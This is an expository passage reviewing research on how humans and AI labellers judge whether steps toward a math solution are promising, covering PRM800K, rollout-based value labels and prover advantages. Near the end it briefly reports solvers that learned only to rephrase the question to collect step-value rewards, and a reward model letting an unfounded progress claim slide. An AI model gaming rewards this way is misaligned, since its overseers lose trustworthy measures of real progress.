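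Tabatabaeian and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the rise in surprisal. The mathematicians may have become frustrated after a long impasse, or deliberately started looking for new connections. The board may also have helped by letting them connect two ideas at a glance. The physicist and mathematician Cristopher Moore told Scientific American that he would like to see the method combined with in-depth interviews about what the mathematicians were thinking. Until researchers know the cause, they cannot treat a rise in surprisal as a sign that the current line of attack is promising, since the mathematician could equally be giving up on it. The idea that prompts a cry of "Oh I see!" may also be wrong.

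This early signal is hard to capture in step labels because it was in the mathematicians' movements. Someone reading their finished solutions would not see it, and the mathematicians might not have been able to report it if asked for a score at that moment.

Recording experts as they think aloud would capture more than a written solution does, and talking does not seem to distort problem solving much. Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, where players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers (*Scaling up the think-aloud method*, 2025). They solved 49% of the problems, compared with 53% for people who were not asked to talk, and took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems tended to be hard for both groups.

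Of the 6,400 recordings, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the task, even though people were automatically prompted to keep talking. Human coders needed more than eight hours to turn 50 recordings into diagrams of the steps people had considered. A language model coded all 4,947 usable recordings in under two hours for $74, but it agreed less well with the human coders than they did with each other.

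### Agreement between mathematicians

Mathematicians can disagree even about whether a proof is valid. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a survey of 109 research-active mathematicians, who disagreed substantially about whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and the mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it did not change their minds when shown a reason others had given for rejecting it, so the disagreement was not simply due to some readers overlooking a flaw.

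This does not make validity labels unreliable in general. In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and realised that many colleagues might not share their view of those two. But there was a strong consensus that the typical proofs, which used standard methods of inference, were valid. Most steps in a competition solution use standard inferences, so experts should usually agree on whether they are correct.

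Mathematicians can agree much less about how good a proof is. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) showed 112 mathematicians, including 47 PhD students, a short proof that for any finite set of points not all on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof came from a book that describes it as "simply the best". Their ratings of its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness all varied widely. In a statistical grouping of the answers, 51 people rated it high on beauty, precision and usefulness, while 36 rated it low on all three.

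The form of the question may explain part of this, because two people with the same opinion of a proof can choose different points on a scale. *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs* (Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, 2021) instead had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same proposition, and they agreed extremely closely about how well the proofs explained it. Experts might likewise agree more about promise if they compared two possible next steps than if they scored each step out of ten.

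Experts who agree on criteria may still score the same proof differently. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), professors agreed on the most important features of a well-written proof, but their scores differed by at least three points on most of the seven student proofs they marked.

Researchers have measured mathematicians' agreement on which lines of attack are promising much less than their agreement on which proofs are valid. The closest evidence concerns arguments that fall short of proof, which mathematicians have to judge by how strongly they support a claim. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos describe an experiment in which 97 mathematicians considered the claim that a certain sequence never contains a perfect square.

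About half of them saw the square roots of the first 12 terms, none of which was a whole number. The rest saw that the terms alternately leave remainders of 2 and 3 when divided by 4. A perfect square always leaves 0 or 1, so none of the terms can be a square. Both groups also learned that a computer had checked the first 10,000 terms.

The remainders are better evidence than the square roots. Squares are rare among large numbers, so a sequence could easily avoid them for 10,000 terms by accident, while a perfect alternation of remainders suggests an underlying rule. On average, the mathematicians agreed, rating the remainders 44 out of 100 for persuasiveness and the square roots 16. But individual ratings of the remainders ranged from 0 to 100, so a single expert's rating would have been a poor guide, even though the group's average was sensible.

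Reputation can also influence such ratings. In another experiment that Weber and colleagues describe, mathematicians rated an informal argument over 17 points more persuasive, on the same scale, if they knew it came from a textbook by the famous mathematician J. E. Littlewood. Deductive proofs showed no such effect, though perhaps only because the proofs were simple. Labels of how promising a step is may be especially prone to this influence, because a labeller usually cannot verify promise line by line.

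Research mathematicians interviewed about their work preferred problems that suited their own tools, so two of them could disagree about which line of attack is promising and both be right. A fair test of agreement would specify the solver and the time remaining, show every expert the same partial attempt, and ask them to compare the same possible next steps.

### Experts and familiar methods

Experts with similar training may also agree because they share a blind spot. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed how a familiar method can keep people from seeing a better one. He gave people five problems about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same method, and then two that could be solved by either that method or a shorter one. For example, to measure 20 units with jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3, one can fill the largest jug, pour off 23 units and then pour off 3 twice, but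 it is much easier to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3.

*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that more than 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method after doing the introductory problems. Luchins then gave them a problem that only the shorter method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who had not done the introductory problems.

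Bilalić and colleagues tested chess players on positions that had a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Even experts often missed the better solution. The familiar one lowered their performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, though it affected stronger experts less.

An earlier chess study by Pertti Saariluoma clearly shows that the familiar solution was the obstacle. Players chose the best solution only 11% of the time when the familiar one was available. A matched group saw the same positions with one piece moved so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and they chose the best solution 69% of the time. Each group had only six players, but the difference is very large.

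Wiley (1998) found that knowledge can also hinder experts outside their own field. Participants had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "glass" for "plate", "broken" and "shot". A baseball fan may think of "home plate" and get stuck on "home". People who knew more about baseball did worse on these misleading items. Bilalić and colleagues object that baseball experts are not experts at word association, so the result does not show that experts are inflexible in their own field. Their own experiments avoid this objection because they tested chess experts on chess.

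An effect similar to the one in chess could distort step labels in mathematics. A labeller who recognises a standard method may rate every step towards it highly and overlook a step that leads to a shorter solution. As long as the standard method works, the labeller has no reason to look further, and the high ratings are justified if promise means only the chance of reaching a solution. But they are seriously mistaken on a problem where that method fails. The chess results and the gap between DeFranco's two groups of mathematicians both suggest recruiting the strongest experts available.

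### Mistaken expectations about open problems

Mathematicians' expectations about unsolved problems are sometimes wrong, and an AI system provided an example in 2026 on a question that Paul Erdős raised in 1946. He asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form two equilateral triangles that share a side and have sides of length one, which gives five such pairs. For large n, suitably scaled square grids give somewhat more than n pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

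In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding an infinite family of arrangements that beat the grids by a fixed power of n. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* notes that the result went against the consensus among mathematicians.

Famous upsets like this one are a selected sample, so they cannot show how often experts are wrong. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, drew a random sample of 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three OpenAI models in turn. Each later model received only the conjectures still unresolved, along with the previous attempts. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 conjectures and proofs of 55, leaving 75 unresolved. Of the proposed counterexamples and proofs, 84% passed a review by a fresh copy of the same model.

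The true share of published conjectures that are false could be higher or lower than 35%. Many of the counterexamples work only because the mathematicians seem to have left out a condition by accident. For example, the models proposed a graph with a single vertex in one case and the trivial group, which has only one element, in another. In such cases the wording was wrong, but the mathematicians' expectation may still be right. Some of the unresolved conjectures may also be false. Jenne and colleagues warn against treating their counts as rates of newly solved problems.

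Their study also suggests that promise is hard to judge from an unfinished attempt. Many unresolved attempts read as if a solution were close, and they contained a median of five to eight statements with proofs, depending on the model. But neither the length of an attempt nor the number of statements with proofs predicted whether the next model would succeed. Of the last model's 11 proofs, seven built on the earlier attempts and four took a different approach.

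Even a reliable failure rate for conjectures would not be enough to tell whether mathematicians are good at choosing what to do next. Someone who is 90% sure that a conjecture is true can sensibly look for a counterexample first, if that takes an hour and a proof might take a year. And if good judges give each of 100 conjectures a 90% chance of being true, about ten should still turn out to be false, and those ten are likely to attract the most attention.

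For Erdős's problem, however, a mathematician's belief about the conjecture is hard to separate from the choice of approach. A mathematician who trusted the conjecture would naturally try to prove that no arrangement does much better than the grids, which was impossible to prove, while one who doubted it would search for better arrangements. Before May 2026, a labeller who shared the consensus might well have given the steps of that search low scores.

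## What human step labels record

In 2022 and 2023, research teams at DeepMind and OpenAI paid people to label the steps of solutions written by language models. The DeepMind team asked only about mistakes, but the OpenAI team also asked whether each step was a sensible thing to try, which is close to asking whether it was promising. The OpenAI team's labels make up the PRM800K dataset, which is therefore a practical test of whether people can express such judgements as step scores.

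### Major mistakes in word problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind gave annotators a reference solution to compare with each of the model's solutions. They counted a step as a major mistake if it contained a false statement or if the solver would have to undo it, so the label could in principle record a bad choice of approach. But a solver rarely has to undo a true statement, because it can ignore one that doesn't help.

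In one problem, a bird flies 300 miles south, 36 miles north and another 110 miles south, and the question is how far apart its two homes are. The solver adds the three distances, writes that the bird travels 446 miles between homes, and answers 446. The correct answer is 300 − 36 + 110 = 374 miles. But the bird does travel 446 miles, and the solver could still have subtracted 36 twice to get 374. On a strict reading, the only major mistake is the final answer, even though the solution went wrong when the solver decided to add the northward miles.

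Annotators mostly agreed about where the first mistake was. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the qualifying test, and the team later dropped four of them for disagreeing too often with the others. The rest chose the same step 92% of the time. They found it harder to judge whether the reasoning was sound in solutions with right answers. They agreed 87% of the time on these, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34, compared with 0.915 for finding the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues think this is because a wrong answer usually comes from a fairly clear-cut mistake. A poor choice of approach often involves no such mistake.

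The team had also asked annotators to correct the mistaken step, but dropped this. Some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model's earlier steps followed a different valid approach.

On these easy problems, a model could learn much of what the human labels recorded without being trained on them. The predictions of a reward model trained only on final answers matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the model's own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer internally, and they warn that this may not hold in other domains.

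They also tried using the PRM to pick each next step from 96 candidates. This is closer to choosing a line of attack than ranking finished solutions is, but it raised the rate of wrong answers by about one percentage point. The first author looked at the failures and often found a valid next step that was not among the 96 candidates. In those cases even perfect labels would not have helped, because the PRM could only choose from the steps the solver proposed.

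### Great, Okay and Bad

OpenAI used harder problems, from a collection of high-school competition mathematics called MATH. Its labellers rated each step Great, Okay or Bad. The paper calls these labels positive, neutral and negative, and the dataset stores them as +1, 0 and −1.

A Great step had to be correct, fit the steps before it and take no more than about 30 seconds to verify. It also had to be insightful, which included "reasonable things a smart human might try while solving the problem". An attempt could be Great even if it led in the wrong direction, as long as this wasn't immediately obvious. OpenAI said it allowed this to teach the AI to recover from failed attempts. Under this rule, looking for a counterexample to the claim that 6 always divides n³ − n would deserve a Great rating, although no counterexample exists.

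The 30-second limit applied to checking whether a step was true. Labellers could use a calculator or look up a theorem, but if they needed pencil and paper, they were supposed to rate the step Bad for being poorly explained. They had no comparable procedure for checking promise. In the problem about tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, a labeller can quickly verify that 20° = 30° − 10°, but finding out whether the substitution helps takes several lines of algebra.

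The label Okay was for correct, reasonable steps that added nothing, such as repeating the problem or remarking that it was hard. It also covered stalling, which OpenAI illustrated with the problem of finding the last digit of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The last digits of the powers of 2 repeat in the cycle 2, 4, 8, 6, and since 10,000 is a multiple of 4, the answer is 6. Writing out the first few powers was Great because it helped reveal the pattern. Labellers were supposed to switch to Okay somewhere between 2⁶ and 2¹⁰, because by then the solver should have noticed the pattern.

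A labeller who followed this example would record more than whether each step is correct. The rating also depends on how long the solver has been doing the same thing, so the labeller would be doing some of the monitoring that Schoenfeld's students failed to do.

The Bad label covered errors, nonsense, suggestions that were unreasonable for the problem, steps that went in circles, and steps that led to "an immediately obvious dead end". Labellers could therefore penalise blatantly poor approaches, but they had no way to express finer differences. A reasonable approach with a 40% chance of success and another with a 10% chance could both be labelled Great.

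The labels are also hard to interpret because OpenAI described them in different ways. In their appendix, Lightman and colleagues require a positive step to make progress towards the solution, and they do not mention credit for reasonable attempts that fail. In the main text, they write that a neutral step may be "a poor suggestion that is technically still valid", though the instructions put unreasonable suggestions under Bad. A neutral label, recorded as 0 in the dataset, could therefore mean a harmless repetition, a stall or a weak idea. OpenAI also told labellers that they did not have to be completely systematic about borderline cases. They could rate a reminder that n! = 1 × 2 × … × n as Great because it was a first step towards the solution, or as Okay because everyone knows it.

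### The greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000

As a sample of the data, OpenAI published a labelled solution to the problem of finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000.

A standard way to find the greatest common divisor of 20! and 200,000 is to factor both into primes. The smaller number, 200,000, is 2⁶ × 5⁵. Of the numbers from 1 to 20, ten are multiples of 2, five of 4, two of 8 and one of 16, so 20! contains 18 factors of 2. It also contains four factors of 5, one each from 5, 10, 15 and 20. Taking the smaller power of each prime gives 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000.

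The solver started by restating the problem, and the labeller rated this 0. It then proposed to "factor both numbers into prime factors and look for the common ones". This strategy is correct, and the reference solution uses it, but the labeller rated it 0 as well. In the third step, the solver wrote that 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴, but that product is 320,000. The labeller rated this step −1 and labelled no later steps.

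The step that chose the line of attack thus got the same score as the step that restated the question. The instructions reserved Okay for restatements that did not set a direction for what to do next, and this step clearly set one. The labeller may have thought the method too standard to count as an insight. A single rating cannot show how often labellers rated such steps Okay. The same step could have received the highest rating under other instructions, such as Liu and colleagues' prompt for the AI judge in *SCOPE-RL*, which lists "choosing strategy" as an example of a useful step.

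The labeller also rated four other candidates for the third step. One repeated the wrong factorisation and got −1. The other three suggested ways to factor one of the two numbers, and all got 0. All four followed the same line of attack, so the labeller was still not comparing different approaches.

Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common factor by repeated division, would have been a real alternative. Dividing 20! by 200,000 leaves a remainder of 40,000, which is the answer because it divides 200,000. This is quick with a calculator that can handle all 19 digits of 20!, but unattractive by hand. Which approach is more promising therefore depends on the solver's tools, and the ratings could not record this.

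The solver made most of its interesting decisions after the third step. It correctly counted the factors of 2 and 5 in 20!, which is the main idea of the solution. It also counted the factors of 3, 7 and every other prime up to 19, which was unnecessary because even its incorrect factorisation of 200,000 contained only 2s and 5s. The labels record neither the good idea nor the unnecessary work.

### Labelling up to the first bad step

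OpenAI first used a different procedure. In phase 1, which produced about 5% of the labels, the solver generated several candidates for each step and labellers rated all of them. If every candidate was bad, labellers could write a step themselves. Otherwise, the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive.

Lightman and colleagues report that these solutions often got stuck in "endless sequences of neutral steps", which sounded reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". Labellers evidently noticed the lack of progress, since they rated the steps neutral, but the procedure gave them no way to send the solver back to try something else. When no candidate step was rated positive, the procedure continued from a neutral one, and for many steps the candidates were nearly the same.

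For phase 2, the solver wrote complete solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first bad step. This made the work cheaper and made process supervision easier to compare with outcome supervision, because process supervision added only the location of the first mistake in each incorrect solution.

Stopping at the first Bad step undermined the aim of teaching recovery. If a solver tries something reasonable that fails and then changes course, labellers can rate the whole episode as long as every step is acceptable. But if they think the attempt was obviously a dead end, they rate it Bad and stop. Even if the solver abandons the attempt in the next line, the dataset will contain the penalty for starting it but no credit for abandoning it.

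The team also chose phase 2 solutions for their mistakes, mostly giving labellers solutions that had wrong answers but high scores from the current PRM. Each of these contained at least one mistake that the PRM had missed, which made it useful for teaching the PRM to find errors. In smaller experiments, selecting solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. But only 13.2% of phase 2 solutions reached the correct answer, compared with 85.1% in phase 1, so labellers saw relatively few cases in which a choice of approach had succeeded.

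The annotators knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one path. This was better than showing them a worked solution, but the answer alone can still make an approach look more promising than it would to the solver. Someone who knows that tan 100° + 4 sin 100° equals −√3 has a good reason to bring in 30° or 60°, since cos 30° and sin 60° both equal √3/2, but the solver has to choose an approach without this clue.

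In the talk *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) said that the team had recruited mathematics and physics PhD students who wanted work similar to a teaching assistant's. Before starting phase 2, these labellers had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. For these questions, the researchers had marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. Passing the test therefore showed that a labeller could find errors, but not that they could tell a promising step from a merely acceptable one. DeFranco's comparison of two groups of mathematicians is a reason not to assume they could.

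### Neutral steps in the scoring

The PRM trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was positive, neutral or negative. Lightman and colleagues tried four ways of turning these estimates into one score for a solution, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative and either multiplying the step scores or taking the lowest one. They tested all four on the same 500 competition problems. The percentages are the share of problems for which the highest-scoring solution had the right answer.

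| Neutral steps | Product of step scores | Lowest step score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by four problems out of 500. Counting neutral steps as positive gains four problems under the product rule but loses one under the lowest-score rule. Lightman and colleagues call the differences minor and used the product rule, with neutral steps counted as positive, in the rest of their work.

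Whether neutral steps count as positive or negative can greatly change a solution's score. Suppose the PRM gives a step a 55% chance of being positive, 42% of being neutral and 3% of being negative. The step scores 0.97 if neutral counts as positive and 0.55 if it counts as negative. Three such steps give a product of about 0.91 or 0.17. But a repetitive or slow step does not make the final answer wrong, so penalising it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Many problems also had plenty of correct sampled solutions, so the PRM could pick one with fewer neutral steps.

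The progress label therefore hardly affected which answers the PRM selected. It could still be useful in training, since the researchers did not train another PRM without the distinction between positive and neutral. All four results come from one PRM trained on all three labels, and the researchers changed only how they combined its estimates. Selection also happens after the solver has finished, too late to prevent wasted effort. Detecting a stall would help much more while the solver is still working, as the endless neutral steps in phase 1 suggest.

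### Better selection without a better solver

Lightman and colleagues succeeded in their main use of PRM800K. The PRM scored 78.2%, compared with 72.4% for their outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of samples. However, the two reward models learned from different sets of solutions. The outcome model's set was about ten times as large, and the PRM's consisted mostly of carefully selected wrong answers.

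For a fairer comparison, the team used the large PRM to label solutions for much smaller reward models, all trained on the same solutions. Step labels beat outcome labels for every amount of data tested, even when the large PRM provided the outcome labels, which reduced the problem of rewarding right answers with faulty reasoning. This is strong evidence that knowing where a solution goes wrong helps a reward model.

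This experiment used only positive and negative labels. A step was labelled negative if the large PRM gave it more than a 20% chance of being negative, and positive otherwise. Step labels therefore kept their advantage without a separate label for progress, although the large PRM had learned from the neutral labels.

Lightman and colleagues print a solution in which their PRM accepts a poor idea. The problem is to find the odd number t between 0 and 23 for which t(t + 2) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. A good approach is to add 1 to t(t + 2), which gives (t + 1)², so (t + 1)² must leave a remainder of 2. Since 5² = 25 leaves a remainder of 2, t + 1 can be 5 or 23 − 5 = 18. That makes t either 4 or 17, and the odd solution is 17.

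The solver instead replaces t + 2 with t − 21, which is legitimate because they differ by 23. It then writes that the result "looks simpler" because it is now a difference of two multiples of t. But t² + 2t was already a sum of two multiples of t, so nothing has become easier. Lightman and colleagues comment that this justification is strange "but the reward model lets it slide". The PRM misses this unfounded claim of progress and flags only the next step, where the solver factors the expression incorrectly.

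The study did not train the solver with reinforcement learning, so it could not show whether a solver would learn to choose better approaches from these labels. In his talk, Lightman said that using the data to train models to write better solutions was an open question. Uesato and colleagues had already tried using step labels to train a solver on grade-school problems. Their PRM chose the best of 96 candidates for each step, and they trained the solver to imitate the resulting solutions. The final system had an error rate of 12.9%, compared with 12.7% when an outcome reward model chose whole solutions for the solver to imitate. The PRM had learned only from labels for major mistakes, so the experiment did not test labels for promise.

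### The same ratings from AI labellers

Human labels are expensive, so later projects often used language models to label steps instead, while others estimate a step's value from rollouts. Many of the projects that used language models kept a version of OpenAI's three ratings, but it was easy to leave out the part about reasonable attempts.

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024), which uses PRM800K to test a method for detecting faulty reasoning, describes a +1 step as one that follows correctly and contributes to solving the problem. An insightful attempt in the wrong direction does not clearly fit this description. *WizardMath* (2023) also uses the labels 1, 0 and −1, with 0 for ambiguous, misleading or unhelpful steps, but its prompt instructs the AI labeller to rate a step −1 if it "leads to a final wrong answer". A sensible attempt can therefore lose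 credit because of how the solution ends.

The prompt in *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to the original. The researchers wanted a PRM that would also work outside mathematics, in subjects such as law and biology. One language model wrote solutions to multiple-choice questions, and a larger one looked for the first BAD step in each, using definitions of GOOD, OK and BAD adapted from OpenAI's. A GOOD step still has to be verifiable and insightful, and it can go in the wrong direction if it represents a logical approach.

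The new prompt defines BAD more broadly. OpenAI's labellers were supposed to penalise immediately obvious dead ends, while the new prompt covers any step that "leads to dead ends". A reasonable attempt that fails later could therefore fit the definitions of both GOOD and BAD. The AI labeller also has the correct answer and the whole solution, so it can judge the attempt in hindsight.

Zeng and colleagues checked the labels by hand for a sample of 30 questions. They agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution had no bad steps and 70% of the verdicts that it had one. From this they estimate that about 75% of the solutions in their dataset have correct labels, and they cite an estimate of about 80% for PRM800K. When they removed the definitions and the correct answer from the prompt, the 83% agreement rate fell to 7%. They did not test the two changes separately, so removing the definitions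 may have mattered less than removing the answer.

The PRM's training labels did not distinguish GOOD steps from OK ones, because the AI labeller reported only the position of the first BAD step, if there was one. Zeng and colleagues labelled that step −1 and every earlier step 1, and discarded the rest of the solution.

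## Promise measured as the chance of success from here

The labellers of PRM800K could give the same top rating to an approach with a 40% chance of success and one with a 10% chance. Where a program can check final answers, researchers can measure the difference without human labellers. They have a solver continue from a partial solution many times and count how many of these continuations, called rollouts, end in the right answer. If 12 out of 30 do, that solver's chance of success from that point is about 40%.

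### Eight attempts from every step

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used such counts to train a PRM without human step labels. It defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". The idea came from Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to judge a position by playing on from it. The procedure has five stages.

1. Language models of two sizes write solutions to problems with known answers, 15 per problem from each model. After removing duplicates, the team had about 170,000 solutions to grade-school word problems and 270,000 to competition problems from MATH.
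2. For every step of every solution, another model, the completer, receives the solution up to that step and finishes it eight times.
3. A program compares the eight final answers with the known one.
4. The step gets a label. The soft label is the share of rollouts that succeeded. The hard label is 1 if at least one succeeded and 0 if none did.
5. A PRM learns to predict the labels from the problem and the steps so far.

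A step from which three of the eight rollouts succeed has a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. If all eight succeed, both labels are 1. Hard labels record only whether any rollout succeeded, so they lose most of the information about promise. Wang and colleagues trained on hard labels because these were easier to fit into ordinary language-model training, and they found that the choice made no substantial difference to the resulting PRM.

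To check the labels, the team annotated 160 steps from word problems by hand. With four rollouts per step and a large completer, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time, but agreement fell when they used more rollouts. With enough attempts, a completer will sometimes reach the right answer from a bad step by chance. If it succeeds 5% of the time from such a step, four rollouts produce a hard label of 1 in about 19% of cases, and 64 rollouts in about 96%.

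The PRM was still useful. Using it to choose among 256 solutions from a 67-billion-parameter solver gave the right answer on 47.0% of the 500 competition problems, compared with 45.3% for an outcome reward model and 45.4% for taking the most common answer. In reinforcement learning, it raised a smaller solver's accuracy on competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

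After this training, however, the PRM did worse than a simple vote at choosing among the improved solver's solutions (41.1% against 42.3%). It had beaten the vote before the training. Wang and colleagues think the PRM was no longer strong enough to supervise the solver. The labels had also measured how likely a different model, the completer, was to succeed, and the improved solver's chances may differ.

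### Value, advantage and two openings

Reinforcement learning has standard names for these quantities. Let s be the problem together with the steps so far, and let a be a possible next step. The value V(s) is the probability that a given solver reaches a correct answer from s. The step value Q(s, a) is the same probability after the solver has added step a. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the steps the solver might take, weighted by how often it takes each one. The advantage of a step is the difference:

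A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A positive advantage means that the step improved the solver's chances, and a negative one means that it reduced them.

Suppose a problem has two openings. Opening A leads to a long routine calculation, and opening B leads to a short argument that depends on a difficult idea. Three solvers each choose A and B equally often but have different chances of success afterwards.

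| Solver | Q after A | Q after B | V before choosing | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weak | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
| Stronger | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.575 | −0.225 | +0.225 |
| Near-perfect | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

The weak solver should choose A, the stronger one should choose B, and the near-perfect one has no reason to prefer either. These choices differ even if all three solvers understand the mathematics correctly, because how promising a line of attack is depends on the solver. There is therefore no single correct ranking of the two openings for a PRM to learn. A mathematician who can carry out the difficult idea will probably rank B first, but a weak solver that followed this advice would succeed 2% of the time instead of 30%.

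Eight rollouts give only a crude estimate of such chances. The weak solver fails all eight rollouts after B with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, in which case B gets a hard label of 0. Opening A gets a hard label of 1 about 94% of the time, but its soft label has a typical error of about 0.16, which is larger than its advantage.

Advantages can also reward the decision to abandon an approach. If the weak solver starts with B, its chance drops from 0.16 to 0.02, an advantage of −0.14. If it then abandons B and starts again with plenty of effort left, its chance returns to 0.16, so the step "let's try something else" has an advantage of +0.14. The two advantages cancel, and the solver loses only the effort it spent on B. PRM800K's human labellers could not credit this step when they had already stopped labelling at the first bad step.

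Researchers sometimes discard the credit, though. Alibaba's Qwen team built a rollout dataset in which they deleted every step after the first one with no successful rollouts, because they considered the validity of the later steps irrelevant. If all eight rollouts failed after B, this rule would delete the solver's decision to abandon B.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step requires 80 continuations. *SCAN* (2025) treats this compute use and the noise in the labels as the two main problems with the method. Training a model on partial solutions, with the final result as the target, takes less compute. *AutoPSV* (2024) includes a proof that an optimally trained model of this kind estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. The method then finds the first step where this estimate falls sharply and labels it as the error.

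### Wrong steps with high value

A sharp fall in value can mean that the solver made an error, or that it made a correct choice it cannot follow up. An error also need not reduce the value.

A solver looking for the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 might write that 200,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁶, when the exponent of 5 should be 5. The error doesn't affect the answer, because 20! contains only four factors of 5, so the solver still gets 2⁶ × 5⁴ = 40,000. The false step may therefore have a value close to 1. On the problem about tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, OpenAI's solver succeeded in 0.1% of attempts. If it begins by correctly restating the problem, its chance presumably stays near 0.1%. That step is harmless, but labelling it from eight rollouts would mark it as a failure more than 99% of the time.

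In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen (2025) distinguish a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solver will succeed later. Training a PRM on rollout labels mixes the two. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note that other researchers use the name PRM for both.

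Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on three kinds of labels. The rollout and AI-judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, while the human labels covered about 264,000 samples from PRM800K. They then tested how accurately each PRM identified the first wrong step in a solution, or the absence of one. The error-finding score below combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, averaged over four sets of problems. The last column gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks when the PRM was used to choose among eight solutions.

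| Source of labels | Error-finding score | Accuracy of chosen solutions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rollouts | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human labellers | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The order of the three PRMs reverses between the two columns. The differences in the last column are small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Still, a model can be better at choosing right answers while being much worse at finding errors. One reason is that accepting faulty reasoning doesn't lower a PRM's score for choosing answers when the final answer is right.

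To get cleaner labels, the team kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the AI judge agreed on where the first error was. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on it found errors as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. The team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, which used the same kind of filter, scored 73.5 at finding errors.

This filter is sensible for a PRM that should detect errors, but it removes many cases that are informative about promise. If a step is correct but every rollout from it fails, the judge marks it correct, the rollouts mark it incorrect, and the filter drops the solution. After filtering, soft labels also worked much worse than hard ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that correct steps with labels below 1 interfere with training a model to recognise correctness, but training a model to estimate promise requires those differences below 1.

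*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a PRM that estimates both the probability that a step breaks a sound argument and the probability that it repairs a faulty one, for example by replacing an earlier mistake. If the argument so far has a 20% chance of being sound, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking a sound argument and a 70% chance of repairing a faulty one, the new chance is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74. The PRM learns from both human step labels and final results. It guided search better than Zhang and colleagues' PRM, by 5.6% on average. Its scores can rise when a solver corrects itself, but they still measure soundness, not promise.

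### Progress as a second solver would see it

The value after a step, Q, depends both on the step and on how good the solver's position was before it. *Rewarding Progress* illustrates the problem with a search that can keep only two partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a strong position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. A search that ranks partial solutions by Q keeps the one produced by the first step and drops the one produced by the second, so it commits early to one line of attack and loses another that was improving.

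The team, from Google and Carnegie Mellon University, therefore proposed rewarding steps for their advantage. But a solver's own advantages add nothing to ordinary reinforcement learning, because the standard training method already compares each step with the average result from the same position. They are also close to zero for a solver that almost always fails. The team's solution was to measure the advantage with a second solver, which they call the prover. The reward for a step becomes

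Q_solver(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a),

where α sets how much the prover's opinion counts. They call a model that predicts the prover's advantages a process advantage verifier.

A very strong prover is a poor choice because it can succeed from almost anywhere, so its advantages are near zero, like those of the near-perfect solver in the example. Using its step values as rewards is worse, since they are high after any harmless step. Solvers trained this way learned only to rephrase the question. A very weak prover fails from almost everywhere, so its advantages don't distinguish between steps either.

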